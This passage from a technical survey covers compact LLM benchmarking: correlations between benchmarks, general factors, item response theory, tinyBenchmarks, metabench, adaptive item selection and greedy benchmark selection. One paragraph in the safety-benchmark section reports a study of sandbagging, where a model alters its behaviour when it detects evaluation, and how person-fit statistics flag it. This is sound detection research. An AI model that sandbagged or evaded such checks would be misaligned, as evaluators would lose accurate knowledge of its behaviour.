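The last column shows the minimum share of variance that the two largest components can hold, which depends on the size of the block. Subtracting the averages leaves six models with at most five components, so the two largest must hold at least two fifths of the variance, even if the scores are random. The observed shares are well above these minimums, but we can't learn much about the structure of 84 models from six. The complete blocks also over-represent the models and benchmarks that developers report most often.

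The hidden-score test is the stronger evidence, but it tests only whether adding an ability improves predictions. With only 23.3% of the cells filled, a third or fourth ability could be real but too faint to estimate, so including it would make the predictions worse. Smola worked with a smaller version of the same collection, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks, and judged that too few models shared scores to estimate its correlations well. "Rank 2" is best read as the amount of structure a predictor can use in this matrix, which is probably less than the amount that exists.

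### A general axis and a remainder

Zeng and Papailiopoulos interpret their first component as general capability. After they filled in the missing scores, all 133 benchmarks had weights of the same sign on it, although filling in scores with two components encourages this result. The reported scores alone are more convincing, because 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlated positively with the component. Their second component separates coding and long-context benchmarks from competition mathematics and agentic search. It doesn't order models by strength, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rank above the much newer GPT-5.5 on it.

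*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, found a similar pattern in a different collection of scores. It used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from the nearest neighbours in the data. The first component, with positive weights, captured only about half the variance. The second was barely larger than random data would produce. It contrasted tasks that involve operating software with vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that ranked highest on this second component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

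In both analyses, several Claude models sit at one end of the smaller axis and a recent GPT model sits near the other. The two axes are not the same, because the benchmarks at their ends differ. Still, part of the variation left after accounting for general capability seems to reflect what particular companies chose to work on. If so, a new company or a change of priorities could alter it.

### From correlated scores to a smaller suite

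These results invite an argument for dropping benchmarks:

1. Scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly across models.
2. They correlate because one general ability determines them all.
3. Benchmarks that measure the same ability provide the same information.
4. So testers can run a few benchmarks and drop the rest.

Benchmark scores correlate in every collection described above, but the claim that a single ability causes this is much harder to support, because quite different causes can produce the same correlation matrix. Krakauer separates a statistical general factor, which summarises the correlations, from a general ability that causes them. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can arise without a general ability. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills, and each benchmark draws on 80 of them at random, with every skill counting equally. Any two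 benchmarks then share 64 skills on average, so their scores correlate at about 64/80 = 0.8. With twelve of these benchmarks, the first component would hold about 82% of the variance, even though no general ability exists.

Epoch AI describes a more practical version of the same ambiguity. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but scores still rise together because customers want all the abilities and developers work on all of them. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI counts the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

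Burnell and colleagues report evidence that also fits poorly with a single ability. Instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow instructions, tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). The researchers compared 29 existing models rather than running an experiment, so some other difference between the models may be responsible.

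Even if a single ability determines the scores on two benchmarks, the benchmarks may not provide the same information. For example, if every strong model scores 98% on an easy benchmark, those scores can't predict which of these models will do best on a hard one.

A tester can drop a benchmark if its scores correlate with those of the remaining benchmarks for the models to be tested, even if no single ability explains the correlation. But a correlation that comes from a shared ability should carry over to new models better than one that comes from developers happening to improve two separate abilities at once.

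### Model size and shared training data

Larger models tend to do better at most tasks, so size alone could make scores correlate across benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor score and its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) tested whether model size explains the overlap, using the scores of 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. Kearns predicted each subtask's scores from the logarithm of the parameter count, using an S-shaped curve, and then correlated the prediction errors. The average rank correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34 out of 19. Size therefore accounts for some of the overlap, but most of it remains. A better measure of scale might explain more, since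 parameter count ignores how much data and computing power went into training.

Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for model size. In an ordinary factor model of the same data, one factor explained 72% of the shared variance. A factor model that included size and allowed for the S-shaped relation had two large factors instead, which explained 41% and 36%. Leaving size out but still allowing for the S-shape gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so most of the change seems to come from how Kearns transformed the scores. The number of large factors therefore depends partly on the scale of measurement.

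Shared training data is another plausible cause. Krakauer notes that developers train most language models on overlapping collections of internet text. Models trained on similar text may acquire similar knowledge and skills. This is hard to test from outside because companies rarely publish their training data. Epoch AI suggests building an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether it correlates with the general component, but without seeing the training data, it is hard to know what would be unusual for a model.

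### Preparation for the test

Models also differ in how much their training resembles a particular benchmark. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, removed much of this difference by fine-tuning every model on the same examples for each benchmark before testing it. They used 61 open models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks that come with training examples. For each benchmark, they tested the version of each model that did best on separate validation questions.

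After equal preparation, the benchmarks ranked models much more similarly. Kendall's coefficient between pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76 on average, and it rose for 274 of the 276 pairs. The first component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%, and from 74% to 93% among Qwen models alone. NQ-Open, a question-answering benchmark, had looked like an outlier, but its average coefficient with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

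In this experiment, uneven test preparation mostly hid the overlap, because a model ranked higher on tests that resembled material it had seen and lower on those that didn't. Some of the smaller components in ordinary score matrices may therefore reflect test preparation, a possibility that Zeng and Papailiopoulos also raise for their second component. Preparation could also add to the overlap when a company trains for every popular benchmark, since its models will do well on all of them.

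The experiment gives some support to the idea of a single ability. For models without instruction tuning, success at predicting ordinary text before the extra training was a good predictor of benchmark rank after it, with an average coefficient of 0.78, so the extra training probably didn't create the agreement between benchmarks. But the first component also rose with the computing power used in pretraining, and the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so scale could account for much of the pattern. Giving every model the same extra training also changes what the test measures. Zhang and colleagues call the result a model's potential, whereas someone assessing a released model usually wants to know what it can do as released, including the effects of any preparation it has already had.

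### Mixing weak and strong models

Wide gaps between models inflate the correlations between benchmarks, just as they inflate a compact suite's rank correlation. A correlation can even come entirely from mixing weak and strong models. Suppose a group of old models averages 40% on each of two benchmarks, and an equally large group of new models averages 60% on each. Within each group, scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of 5 points, and scores on the two benchmarks are unrelated. The correlation across all the models is 0.8, but knowing which of two new models scores higher on one benchmark doesn't help predict which scores higher on the other.

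More often, a real relation exists and a narrower group of models makes it look weaker, which statisticians call *range restriction*. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.95 across all models, and each has a standard deviation of 20 points. Now consider only models whose standard deviation on the first benchmark is a quarter as large, 5 points. If the line that predicts the second benchmark from the first stays the same, and so does the scatter around it, the new correlation is

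$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}} = \frac{0.25 \times 0.95}{\sqrt{1-0.9025+0.0564}} \approx 0.61,$$

where $u$ is the ratio of the new spread to the old one. The explained share of variance drops from 90% to 37%.

| | All models | Models with a quarter of the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Typical error when guessing the group's average | 20 points | 7.8 points |
| Typical error when predicting from the first benchmark | 6.2 points | 6.2 points |
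| Pairs of models in the same order on both benchmarks | 90% | 71% |

The last row assumes bell-shaped scores. The prediction is off by 6.2 points in both groups. That error may be acceptable to a tester who wants an approximate score, but among similar models the prediction is barely better than guessing the average. A developer choosing between two recent models therefore learns little from a correlation that includes models from five years earlier.

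Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. It warns that these figures depend strongly on the range of models tested. METR Time Horizons, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, has results for models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Results on Fiction.liveBench, by contrast, start in December 2024.

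Range restriction also complicates claims that general capability is splitting into separate abilities. Krakauer analysed four benchmarks, grouping models by period. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onward. Krakauer suggests that models trained for reasoning had begun to specialise. That may be right, but a group of uniformly strong models, some of them near the top of the scale, would produce the same drop. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

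### What an inferable score says about a benchmark

If other scores predict a benchmark well, a tester can usually skip it for similar models and expect about the same prediction error as before. The benchmark may still measure something the others don't. In the example based on Thomson's idea, every benchmark draws on some skills that another one leaves out, yet the scores correlate at 0.8. Kearns argues that evidence for a separate mathematical ability would require mathematics benchmarks to correlate more with one another than with, say, history trivia. Epoch AI found a small gap in that direction, 0.79 versus 0.68. This is only weak evidence for a separate ability, but one could still exist, especially if developers have been improving mathematics and everything else together.

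A score that is hard to predict may be only noise. On a 30-item benchmark where models score around 50%, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 9 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, even perfect knowledge of them would explain only 63% of the variance in the observed scores. A tester should rerun such a benchmark or add items before treating it as a source of unique information. Ilić and Gignac found the same tendency in their data, where the average correlation among the six tests with 52 items or fewer was 0.63 instead of 0.73.

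Zeng and Papailiopoulos say their method identifies scores that can currently be inferred, not benchmarks that nobody needs. Running a benchmark can reveal which tasks a model fails, whether it has probably seen the test before, and how it handles unfamiliar data, none of which a predicted score can show. Developers also use benchmark results to decide what to improve. If they stopped running a benchmark because its score was predictable, they might neglect the skill it tests, and the score could then become harder to predict.

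## Item response theory as a way to choose questions

A benchmark worth keeping may still contain thousands of items that reveal little about a particular model, because they are so easy or so hard for it that the result is almost certain in advance. Item response theory quantifies how much each item reveals. An analyst uses source models' results to estimate how hard each item is and how sharply success on it depends on ability. A tester can then calculate how much each item would narrow the ability estimate for a new model.

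### The two-parameter logistic model

Suppose one number, θ, describes how able a model is. A chance of success has to lie between 0 and 1, but ability has no natural limits, so the chance can't rise in a straight line with ability. Its log-odds can, because the logarithm of $P/(1-P)$ can take any value. The two-parameter logistic model, which Frederic Lord and Allan Birnbaum developed for educational tests, assumes this straight line for model $i$ on item $j$:

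$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = a_j(\theta_i-b_j), \quad \text{so} \quad P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}.$$

The *difficulty* $b_j$ is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of solving the item. The *discrimination* $a_j$ sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by $e^{a_j}$. On an item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 2, moving from ability 0 to ability 1 raises the chance of success from 50% to 88%. With discrimination 0.5, it rises only to 62%.

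The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. The unit is arbitrary too. Analysts usually set the source models' mean ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so an ability of 1.5 means 1.5 standard deviations above the mean of those models.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits three versions of the model to 53 response matrices. The one-parameter, or Rasch, version gives all items the same discrimination. The three-parameter version adds a floor $c_j$ for lucky guesses, so that $P = c_j + (1-c_j)P^{*}$, where $P^{*}$ is the two-parameter formula. On a four-choice question, $c_j$ might be about 0.25. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* compares such versions on eight safety benchmarks. Equal discrimination fitted badly on all eight, and a guessing floor improved the fit on one at most.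 But those benchmarks use free-text answers, where guessing matters less, so the finding about the floor may not carry over to multiple-choice tests.

### Fitting the items, then scoring a new model

Write $x_{ij}=1$ if source model $i$ solved item $j$ and 0 if it failed. If results are independent once ability is known, the probability of the whole response matrix is

$$L=\prod_i\prod_j P_{ij}^{\,x_{ij}}(1-P_{ij})^{1-x_{ij}}.$$

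The difficulty is that nobody knows the abilities either. The standard solution, *marginal maximum likelihood*, treats ability as a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution and averages over it. In practice the analyst starts with rough item parameters and alternates between two steps:

1. For each source model, calculate how probable each level of ability is, given its answers and the current item parameters.
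2. Refit each item's $a$ and $b$ by logistic regression of its results on ability, weighting the ability levels by those probabilities.

The analyst stops when the parameters barely change between iterations. Bayesian methods instead estimate a probability distribution over the parameters. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of parameters from this distribution, while variational inference approximates it with a simpler one, which is faster but less exact.

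To score a target model, the tester holds the item parameters fixed and looks for the ability that makes its answers most probable. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives

$$\sum_j a_j\,\bigl(x_j-P_j(\theta)\bigr)=0.$$

The estimate is the ability at which the expected number of correct answers equals the observed number, with each answer weighted by its item's discrimination. If the model solves every item, no finite ability meets this condition. Testers therefore often add a prior, an assumption that extreme abilities are rare, which pulls the estimate towards the average.

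Item parameters also need priors, because the fitted discrimination grows without limit if an item happens to divide the source models perfectly. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested the effect of priors by splitting the source models into two halves and fitting each separately. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of it in the other without priors, and 68% with them. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, priors raised the figure from 38% to 76%. Without priors, a method that picks the most discriminating items would largely have picked items whose estimates were high by chance.

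### Fisher information and the standard error

The left side of the equation above is a sum of terms $a(x-P)$, one for each item. At the true ability each term averages zero, and its variance is $a^2$ times the variance of a yes-or-no result. That variance is the item's *Fisher information*:

$$I_j(\theta)=a_j^2\,P_j(\theta)\,\bigl(1-P_j(\theta)\bigr).$$

Information peaks at $a_j^2/4$, where ability equals difficulty and the result could go either way. For independent items it adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is approximately

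$$\mathrm{SE}(\theta)\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_j I_j(\theta)}}.$$

An item with $a=2$ and $b=0$ has information $4\times0.5\times0.5=1.0$ at ability 0, where the chance of success is 50%. At ability 3 the chance of success is 99.75%, and the information drops to $4\times0.9975\times0.0025\approx0.01$.

| Ability of the target model | Chance of solving the item | Information per item | Standard error from 25 such items | Such items needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
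|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.2 | 25 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.31 | 60 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.75 | about 350 |
| 3 | 99.75% | 0.01 | 2.0 | about 2,500 |

The result in the last row is worse than it looks, because a model of ability 3 gets all 25 items right about 94% of the time, and the tester can learn only that its ability is high from a perfect score.

A tester who expects both kinds of model could use 12 items of difficulty 0 and 13 of difficulty 3. The standard error is then a little under 0.3 at both abilities, but it rises to 0.47 halfway between them because highly discriminating items are informative only over a narrow range. At ability 3, an item with $b=0$ and a discrimination of only 0.5 provides nearly four times as much information as one of the 12 items above, although at ability 0 it provides a sixteenth as much.

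### tinyBenchmarks

Most users want a benchmark score rather than an ability estimate, so a compact suite needs a way to convert the estimate into a score. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method and released 100-item versions of several popular benchmarks. Its largest data set held the results of 395 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which contain about 29,000 items. Three quarters of the models served as source models. The procedure has five steps.

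1. Fit a logistic model with several abilities, in which $a_j\theta_i$ becomes a weighted sum over 2, 5, 10 or 15 abilities. The number is whichever predicts held-out results best.
2. Describe each item by its fitted parameters, which are at most 16 numbers, and sort the items into 100 clusters with similar parameters.
3. Keep the item nearest the centre of each cluster, and give it a weight $w_j$ equal to the cluster's share of all items.
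4. Run the target model on those 100 items. The weighted average of the results, $A=\sum w_jx_j$, is a first estimate of the full score.
5. Estimate the target model's abilities from its answers and use them to correct the first estimate.

The correction starts from the *p-IRT* estimate. It counts the real results on the set $S$ of items that the tester ran, and fills in the predicted probability $\hat P_j$ for every other item:

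$$\hat Z=\frac{1}{N}\Bigl(\sum_{j\in S}x_j+\sum_{j\notin S}\hat P_j\Bigr).$$

For example, if a model solves 70 of 100 items from a 1,000-item benchmark, and its predicted chances of solving the other 900 average 66%, the p-IRT estimate of its accuracy is (70 + 594)/1,000 = 66.4%.

This estimate varies little from one choice of items to another, but it is biased if the logistic model fits badly. The weighted average has the opposite weakness. The *gp-IRT* estimate therefore mixes them:

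$$\hat Z_{\text{gp}}=\lambda A+(1-\lambda)\hat Z,\qquad \lambda=\frac{B^2}{B^2+v/n}.$$

$B$ is the typical bias of p-IRT. Maia Polo and colleagues measure this bias by fitting the items on some source models and predicting the scores of others. $v/n$ is the variance of the weighted average with $n$ items. If the weighted average in the example is 71%, $B$ is 3 points and $v$ is 0.05, then λ is 0.64 and the final estimate is 69.4%. With only ten items, λ would be 0.15 and the estimate would depend mostly on the logistic model.

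In tests from early 2024, the best strategies came within about 2 points of the full score on average on every benchmark, using 100 items or fewer per component benchmark. For MMLU, they used 100 items instead of 14,000, and among 99 target models the error exceeded 4 points only for one extremely weak model. For 40 models specialised in fields such as code, biology or finance, clustering items by their fitted parameters also held up better than clustering them by raw patterns of right and wrong answers.

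Maia Polo and colleagues also tested the newest quarter of the models separately and found errors of the same size. But those models all came out within about three weeks of each other, so the test involved no real change in model generation. The researchers expected larger errors for models that fail simple questions but solve complicated ones, and when capabilities improve rapidly.

### metabench

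In *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) used data from the same leaderboard but for far more models, 5,055 of which had results on all six benchmarks. They first discarded items that nearly every model solved and items unrelated to the total score. For each benchmark, they then drew 10,000 random subsets of the remaining items, checked how well a regression on each subset's score predicted the full score, and kept one subset of 350 items that predicted it well.

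They then fit a logistic model with a single ability to each benchmark. They divided the range of abilities into bands and kept the most informative item in each band, so that the suite would include items near the level of both strong and weak models. This left 858 items, under 3% of the original 28,632. Finally, they used regression to predict the full scores from the abilities estimated on those items. The regression uses abilities from all six benchmarks together, so a model's mathematics answers can improve the estimate of its science score.

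On a held-out tenth of the models, the root mean squared error averaged 1.24 points across the six individual benchmarks and was 0.58 points for their average score. The mean absolute error on MMLU was 0.97 points, about half of what tinyBenchmarks reported.

The comparison is confounded because metabench had many times more source models and drew its targets from the same pool. Many leaderboard entries are closely related, and it is easy to predict the scores of a near-copy of a source model.

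Kipnis and colleagues doubted that tinyBenchmarks could fit up to 15 abilities to 395 models. The objection matters if the parameters are of interest, since each item's 16 parameters would be estimated from about 300 right-or-wrong results. It matters less for the score estimates, which Maia Polo and colleagues checked on held-out models.

### Choosing items as the test goes on

tinyBenchmarks and metabench are static, meaning that every target model gets the same items. The information formula suggests adapting instead, since the best item depends on the model's ability. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied a standard procedure from computerized exams. The tester estimates the target's ability from its answers so far, runs the unused item with the most information at that ability, updates the estimate and repeats until the budget runs out.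 The final ability estimate replaces accuracy as the score.

Hofmann and colleagues fitted a separate one-ability logistic model for each of the six benchmarks, using leaderboard results from 102 pretrained models. They then tested the method on 61 to 94 saved checkpoints from each of six training runs. One measure was *rank distance*, the error, in places, when a model's rank on one benchmark, such as ARC Challenge, is used to predict its rank on another that targets the same skill, such as MMLU. The other was *total variation*, the sum of the jumps between successive checkpoints divided by the overall change, so a smooth training curve scores low.

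| Static suite | Items per benchmark | Rank distance: static | Rank distance: adaptive | Total variation: static | Total variation: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor Points | 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 28.3 | 10.7 |
| Anchor Points | 50 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 100 | 9.8 | 8.7 | 30.5 | 6.1 |
| metabench | 143 on average | 8.7 | 8.6 | 17.9 | 5.5 |

Adaptive choice predicted ranks barely better than metabench did, but it made the training curves more than three times smoother. Hofmann and colleagues also tested randomly drawn items while keeping the ability scale. With 500 items, the rank distance was almost the same as with adaptive choice (8.4 against 8.3), but the total variation was more than twice as high (10.9 against 4.9). The gain in rank prediction therefore comes mostly from scoring by ability, while the gain in smoothness comes mostly from adapting the items.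 This also addresses an earlier finding by Madaan and colleagues that compact suites based on item response theory make training curves noisier. Hofmann and colleagues confirmed this for tinyBenchmarks and metabench, and traced it to the fixed choice of items.

An adaptive tester can also stop when the standard error of the ability estimate is small enough. When Hofmann and colleagues evaluated checkpoints from one training run, they stopped testing each checkpoint once the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. This took around 20 HellaSwag items early in training and over 80 midway, so any fixed number of items would have been too many early on or too few midway.

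The adaptive procedure rarely picks items with wrong answer keys, because these tend to have low discrimination. Adaptive tests of 100 MMLU questions contained about 0.01 mislabeled questions on average, compared with 0.75 for random tests of the same length. To estimate the original benchmark score, which includes the mislabeled questions, the tester has to add a regression or p-IRT step.

### Safety benchmarks

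Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, carried the adaptive procedure over to six safety benchmarks, with a safe response in place of a correct one. They also built static subsets from the same fitted parameters. The simplest static rule adds up each item's information over all source models and takes the highest totals. A better one, which they call Marginal Fisher, adds one item at a time, choosing the item that most reduces the summed standard errors of the source models,

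$$\sum_m \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_{j\in S} I_j(\theta_m)}}.$$

The difference matters when many models have similar abilities. Simple totals continue to select items aimed at those models even after the suite measures them well, while marginal Fisher selects items for models that the suite still measures badly. With 51 items from Anthropic's red-teaming benchmark, marginal Fisher reached a rank correlation of 0.87 with the full results, compared with 0.68 for simple totals.

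Spagliardi and colleagues held out ten models in each of 70 to 100 random splits and compared the models' ranking on the subset with their ranking on the full benchmark.

| Benchmark | Models | Items | Adaptive items for a rank correlation of 0.90 | Marginal Fisher with as many items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 (risky requests) | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.88 |
| Anthropic Red Team (adversarial dialogues) | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.87 |
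| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 |
| SimpleSafetyTests (quick screening) | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.90 |
| WMDP (hazardous biology knowledge) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.85 |
| SafetyBench (multiple-choice safety questions) | 29 | 11,435 | not reached with 3,000 | 0.82 |

Adapting the items to each model raised the correlation by a few hundredths at most. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend adaptive selection when efficiency matters most, and static subsets when every model should be tested on the same items. Their headline result uses six of 5,694 items, a reduction of 99.9%. But a correlation of 0.90 is a modest standard for ten models that differ widely, and six items can't cover the 314 risk categories in AIR-Bench.

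On SafetyBench, items chosen using item response theory did worse than random items. Holding out ten of the benchmark's 29 models left only 19 for estimating the difficulty and discrimination of more than 11,000 items. With so few source models, many of the items with the highest fitted discrimination probably scored that high by chance, though Spagliardi and colleagues don't offer this explanation.

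They also argue that estimated ability separates models that the raw safety score can't. On the red-teaming benchmark, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Some of that spread is real, but a score of 99.9% on 1,000 items means a single failure, so at the top of the scale the estimate depends heavily on which item the model failed and on the prior.

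*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found similar savings with more models. About ten adaptively chosen items ranked held-out models at 0.92 to 0.94 on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. The paper also uses the fitted items to check individual results with a *person-fit* statistic, which compares the probability of a model's answers with what is normal for its estimated ability. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones gets a poor value, even if its total score is ordinary.

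The paper tested this on *sandbagging*, in which a model behaves differently because it detects that it is being evaluated. Models received prompts to be as cautious as possible, either throughout the test or only on certain items. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, person-fit flagged at least 80% of the cases of selective caution but only 35% of the cases of uniform caution, which look like the honest answers of a more cautious model. Comparing a model's ability estimate from 40 items with its earlier estimate caught 84% of the uniform cases. A model trained to evade such checks might be much harder to catch than one following a prompt.

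### When one ability is not enough

All of these calculations depend on the logistic model being roughly right. Its most visible simplification is that it gives each AI model a single ability, and this fails on the eight safety benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found that one factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities and three explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench also refused more harmless ones on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.77 and −0.67 between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. A single "safety ability" would hide this trade-off, which evaluators want to see.

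Capability benchmarks come closer to fitting a single factor. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a strong general factor that did not fully explain the relationships between benchmarks. MMLU and GSM8K shared variance beyond this factor, which the paper attributes to the mathematical questions in MMLU. HellaSwag and TruthfulQA were negatively correlated after controlling for the general factor.

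Fitting a single ability to a benchmark that tests several is especially harmful when the fit is used to choose questions. Suppose 90% of a benchmark tests knowledge and 10% tests an unrelated skill. The fitted ability will be close to knowledge, so the other items will show low discrimination and the tester will almost never run them. The compact suite will then give a precise estimate of knowledge but almost no information about the other skill.

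One response is to fit several abilities, as tinyBenchmarks does, but this requires more data and has had mixed results. Hofmann and colleagues tried it with 102 source models and got worse results. Kipnis and colleagues had thousands of models and still chose single abilities by cross-validation. Fitting each benchmark, or each group of related benchmarks, separately and giving each its own share of items has worked. On the safety suite, 25 items reserved for truthfulness ranked models on TruthfulQA with a correlation of 0.73. Spreading the same number of items over one test for all eight benchmarks lowered the correlation to 0.60.

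Analysts can check whether a model needs several abilities or only one. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) fits each pair of benchmarks twice, once with a shared ability and once with a separate ability for each benchmark, and compares the fits. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends item factor analysis, a method for finding extra dimensions among individual items. These dimensions may reflect unwanted influences, such as answer format or leaked test questions.

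### Correlated items carry less information

Information adds up across items only if responses to them are independent once ability is known, and in practice they often aren't. Two questions about birds both require knowledge of birds, so a model that does unexpectedly well for its ability on one will probably do well on the other.

*Enough is enough*, a short research project on the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH, works out the cost. Call the gap between a result and its predicted probability the *residual*, and let ρ be the average correlation between the residuals of two items. If each of $n$ items has information $I$, the error in the estimated ability is approximately the sum of the terms $a_j(x_j-P_j)$ divided by $nI$. The variance of that sum is $nI$ for independent items. With correlation, each of the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs adds $\rho I$, so

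$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{nI+n(n-1)\rho I}{(nI)^2}=\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{nI},\qquad I_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nI}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

As $n$ grows, the effective information approaches a ceiling of $I/\rho$. In the earlier example, 25 items with information 1.0 each gave a standard error of 0.2. If $\rho$ is 0.05, those items provide about as much information as 11 independent ones, and the standard error is 0.30. Adding more items of the same kind could not bring it below 0.22.

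For Omni-MATH, the project's best estimate of ρ was much smaller, at 0.0008, based on about 1,000 items and 70 models. With that ρ, the ceiling would be roughly 1,260 independent items, the full benchmark would be worth about 560, and a random 100 items would be worth about 93. Correlation would therefore barely reduce the precision of a compact suite of random items. It would mostly limit the precision gained by making a benchmark ten times longer.

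This is reassuring but may not hold. The derivation assumes that items carry equal information, which is false according to the project, and it uses correlations across different models in place of repeated runs of one model. ρ is also hard to measure. Random sets of 200 items gave an estimate of 0.0015, with a standard deviation of 0.0010. Selected items may also be more correlated than random ones. Near-duplicates predict each other well, which can inflate their fitted discrimination, and a rule that maximises information will then pick both. A tester can guard against this by checking the residuals of the chosen items and limiting how many come from one topic.

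### Few source models, or unusual ones

An item's difficulty and discrimination depend on the models that supplied the data, and Spagliardi and colleagues warn against reading them as fixed properties of the item. If a new training method made one type of question easy and left others as hard as before, the old parameters would give inaccurate ability estimates for models trained with it. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items no source model solved all receive practically the same maximum difficulty, so a model stronger than every source model quickly reaches items whose difficulties the fitted scale doesn't distinguish. They advise refitting regularly, which raises the problem of linking new items to the old scale.

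Even without such changes, the parameters are only estimates. For an item of average difficulty with a discrimination of 1, the standard error of the difficulty would be about 0.5 with 19 source models, 0.22 with 102 and 0.03 with 5,000, even if the models' abilities were known exactly. The formula $1/\sqrt{\sum I}$ leaves out this uncertainty, so its standard errors are too small when there are few source models.

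Jiang and colleagues compared marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a neural network method in simulations, where the true parameters are known. The classical methods could become too slow to use on large benchmarks. The faster methods could misjudge single items, and their rankings were sometimes unreliable when there were few models or when abilities were unevenly spread. This is a problem for building compact suites, because analysts are most likely to need the faster, less reliable methods on the large benchmarks that most need shrinking.

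tinyBenchmarks used variational inference, but it tested its results on real held-out models, so the simulations don't overturn them. The simulations do weaken claims about single items, and claims for benchmarks that have a few dozen source models and no test on held-out models.

Fit checks catch some of these failures. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) ranks models by overall success and items by how often models solve them, then measures how far individual results depart from that order. It also checks that separate runs of the fitting algorithm agree, but they can agree even if the logistic model is wrong, because agreement shows only that the algorithm has converged. Comparing predicted and observed success rates for each item is also a weak check. Spagliardi and colleagues report differences of at most 0.04, but each item has its own difficulty parameter,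 which can match the item's average success rate even if the logistic model wrongly predicts which models solve it. Predicting held-out results is a stronger check, and refitting on half the source models shows directly whether the same items would be chosen again.

The remaining remedy is to use more source models. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* calls for evaluators to publish results for every item in a common format, which would let analysts pool response matrices that are now scattered or private. A thousand variants of one open model would add little, because their answers are so similar. Expensive agent benchmarks may have results from only four systems, too few for an analyst to estimate discriminations. Spagliardi and colleagues advise running the full benchmark when it is small or when the tester will use it only once.

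## Submodular selection and the choice of objective

The Marginal Fisher rule chooses items one at a time, each time adding the item that most improves on those already chosen. A tester can choose whole benchmarks in the same way, without any model of ability. The tester first estimates the correlations between benchmarks from the source models' scores and picks an *objective*, a formula that gives every set of benchmarks a value. The tester then builds a set by repeatedly adding the benchmark that raises this value most. This procedure is quick, and if the objective is monotone and submodular (both defined below), it is guaranteed to come reasonably close to the highest possible value. But a set with a high value can still predict the remaining scores badly, so the choice of objective matters at least as much as the guarantee.

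### Greedy selection and its guarantee

Checking every set is rarely practical. There are about 4.2 million ways to choose 5 of MMLU's 57 subjects, and about 68 trillion ways to choose 10 benchmarks from 114. Scoring each benchmark separately and taking the top ten is fast, but if the best benchmark has a near-copy, the copy will rank second. *Greedy selection* avoids both problems. It starts with the empty set, adds the benchmark that raises the objective most, recalculates how much each remaining benchmark would add, and repeats. Choosing 10 benchmarks from 114 this way takes 1,095 evaluations of the objective.

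Write $F(A)$ for the value of a set $A$. The objective is *monotone* if adding a benchmark never lowers the value. It is *submodular* if a benchmark adds less, or at most the same, when the set already contains more. Formally, for every set $A$ contained in a larger set $B$, and every benchmark $v$ outside $B$,

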